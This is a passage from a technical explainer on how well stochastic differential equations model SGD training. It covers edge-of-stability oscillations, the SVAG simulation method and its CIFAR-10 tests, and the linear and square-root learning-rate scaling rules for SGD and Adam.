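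The equations also explain why full-batch training stays near the edge. Suppose that descending the loss increases the largest curvature at a rate S. Once the curvature passes 2/η, any small spread in that direction grows, and the spread pushes the mean towards lower curvature. The two effects balance at

h = 2/η and σ² = 2S/|∇h|²

if we leave out a correction of order η. For a single run, σ² is the squared amplitude of a back-and-forth oscillation across the valley, not the variance of random noise. An OU process fitted to such a run would mistake this regular oscillation for diffusion.

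Schmid and Murray compared the equations with ensembles of trained networks. The first was 800 runs of a two-layer linear network with eight parameters, all started from the same point. At high learning rates and small batch sizes, the equations predicted the average loss and the direction of the updates much better than gradient flow did. The spread between runs grew briefly each time the network learned part of the task. The equations predicted the timing of these peaks but overestimated their height, and the error was larger when the distribution across runs was more skewed.

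The other ensemble consisted of 256 runs of a 4,753-parameter network that learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The equations predicted the mean parameters over 200 steps to within the ensemble's sampling error. Ignoring the spread typically increased the error by 4–13%, depending on the batch size. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value for large and medium batches. With batches of 32, some runs diverged and the prediction failed.

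The equations fail because they neglect skewness and all higher moments, so they require a nearly Gaussian distribution across runs. Variation in curvature between batches produces heavy tails, which make even the measured variance depend on a few extreme runs. The equations also can't describe runs that settle in different minima. In a one-parameter example, they correctly predicted that runs at a high learning rate would leave a sharp minimum. But the predicted variance diverged during the escape, and Schmid and Murray had to restart the calculation from simulated values.

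Both main tests used gradient flow as the comparison, which has no noise, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the finite-step terms and how much from noise that an ordinary SDE would also include. The size of the covariance matrix is another limit, since it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

### Testing the SDE by simulation

Errors in the steepest directions do not necessarily affect quantities such as test accuracy. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*. A standard simulation of the SDE requires the full gradient and the noise covariance at many small time steps, which is too much computation for a deep network. Their method, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), simulates the SDE using only batch gradients.

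SVAG replaces each SGD step with ℓ smaller steps at a learning rate of η/ℓ. Each of these uses two independent batches, whose gradients it combines with the weights

(1 + √(2ℓ − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2ℓ − 1))/2

The weights sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares sum to ℓ, so the noise variance is ℓ times as large. For ℓ = 8, the weights are about 2.44 and −1.44. Together, the ℓ small steps have the same average movement and noise variance as one SGD step, apart from changes in the gradient along the way. With ℓ = 1, the method is ordinary SGD, and as ℓ grows it converges to the SDE with an error of order 1/ℓ.

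Li, Malladi and Arora trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with values of ℓ from 1 to 32. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every ℓ, so the SDE described SGD well by this measure. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves for large ℓ converged to one another but not to SGD's curve.

Non-Gaussian noise is an unlikely explanation for such failures. In a separate experiment, test accuracy depended strongly on the covariance of the noise but hardly on the shape of its distribution. SGD with a batch size of 125 reached 89.4%, full-gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%, and full-gradient descent without noise reached 75.5%.

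They also derived a condition under which the SDE must fail for scale-invariant networks trained with weight decay. In such a network, each gradient step adds on average η²(G + N) to the squared length of the weight vector, where G is the average squared length of the full gradient and N is the average total variance of the noise. In the SDE, the full gradient moves the weights smoothly along a sphere without changing their length, so only the noise term η²N is added. The SDE therefore predicts the wrong length unless G is much smaller than N. Ignashin and colleagues add this same missing squared gradient to the noise.

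By the theorem, if G exceeds N at equilibrium, then at least one of the squared weight length, G and N must differ between SGD and the SDE by a factor of more than √2. A researcher can check whether G exceeds N from gradients, without simulating the SDE. The converse doesn't hold, so a run in which G does not exceed N may still deviate from the SDE.

Later work extends the defence to other optimizers. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) reports that its SDEs track several optimizers across a range of network architectures. In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026) used SDEs to study training with added privacy noise, where a smaller privacy budget ε means more noise. They predicted that the final loss scales as 1/ε² for SGD and as 1/ε for a method that uses only the signs of the gradients. Experiments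 on a quadratic loss and two logistic regressions matched these predictions.

These results are compatible with the failures near the edge of stability, because an SDE can predict accuracy well and still be wrong about the curvature of the region that training reaches. A loss or accuracy curve combines the effects of all directions, so a large error in a few of them may hardly change it. Schmid and Murray cite evidence from *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that simulated SDEs don't stabilize at the curvature where SGD does.

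Small batches can also cause problems for continuous-time models. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites a comparison of trajectories that addresses possible deviations when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is large. This is consistent with the role of Γ, which grows as the batch size falls.

Theorists still use the SDE for very small learning rates. In *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) study a class of losses with many local minima. They prove that the number of steps needed to get close to the global minimum grows exponentially with the dimension at any sufficiently small fixed rate, but only polynomially with a suitable decaying rate. Their argument starts from an SDE with constant Gaussian noise, and they need an additional assumption to extend the result to discrete SGD, whose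 early steps are large.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch size

Larger batches let more processors work in parallel, but they reduce the gradient noise. The linear scaling rule compensates by multiplying the learning rate η by the same factor q as the batch size B. The SDE gives one justification for the rule, because its noise depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B, so the rule leaves the equation unchanged. Each step then covers q times as much time, so training should reach the same distribution of results in 1/q as many steps.

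The rule can also work where the SDE fails. Suppose that each example's gradient does not depend on θ. One step with qB examples and a learning rate of qη then moves the parameters exactly as far as q ordinary steps that use the same examples, whatever the distribution of the noise. Li, Malladi and Arora give another example, in which the rule holds at every batch size even though SGD never resembles the SDE. The rule requires that the gradients change little over q steps.

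Curvature limits how far the batch size and learning rate can be scaled together. Suppose we raise the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and the learning rate by the same factor of 8. In a direction where ηh, the product of learning rate and curvature, was 0.01, it becomes 0.08, and the stationary variance rises by less than 4%. Where it was 0.1, it becomes 0.8, and the variance rises by 58%. Where it was 0.3, it becomes 2.4, and SGD becomes unstable. The network then has to move to a region with lower curvature, so the larger batch no longer reproduces the original run.

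For scale-invariant networks, Li, Malladi and Arora estimate the limit from a single small-batch run. With their tolerance of √2, the rule must fail when

q > 2(1 + N/G)

A larger batch reduces the noise N but not the full gradient G, and at this point the gradient is no longer negligible. If N is four times G at a batch size of 128, for example, the rule must fail for batches larger than 1,280. In their experiments with two types of image classifier, this limit was close to the batch size at which the rule actually failed. They counted the rule as failing when the test error was more than 20% above the lowest. The agreement is slightly weaker than it looks, because they chose the tolerance of √2 because it worked well in these experiments. Still, the limit predicted the failure at 1,024 that SVAG confirmed.

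Adam needs a different rule because, when noise dominates, it moves a parameter about η√n in n steps regardless of batch size. Training on the same number of examples with batches q times as large takes n/q steps, so the learning rate must grow by a factor of √q to keep this distance the same. The systematic part of the movement also stays the same, because the smaller noise makes the mean of Adam's rescaled gradient √q times as large. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives this square-root rule from an SDE for Adam and tests the approximation with a version of SVAG.

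Adam's two running averages must also change so that they cover the same number of examples. Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025), in *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, show that the corresponding limit requires the batch size, and 1 − β for each average, to grow in proportion to η². Quadrupling the batch size then doubles the learning rate and changes the usual β values from 0.9 and 0.999 to 0.6 and 0.996. At ten times the batch size, the first β reaches zero, so momentum disappears and the rule can't be extended further.
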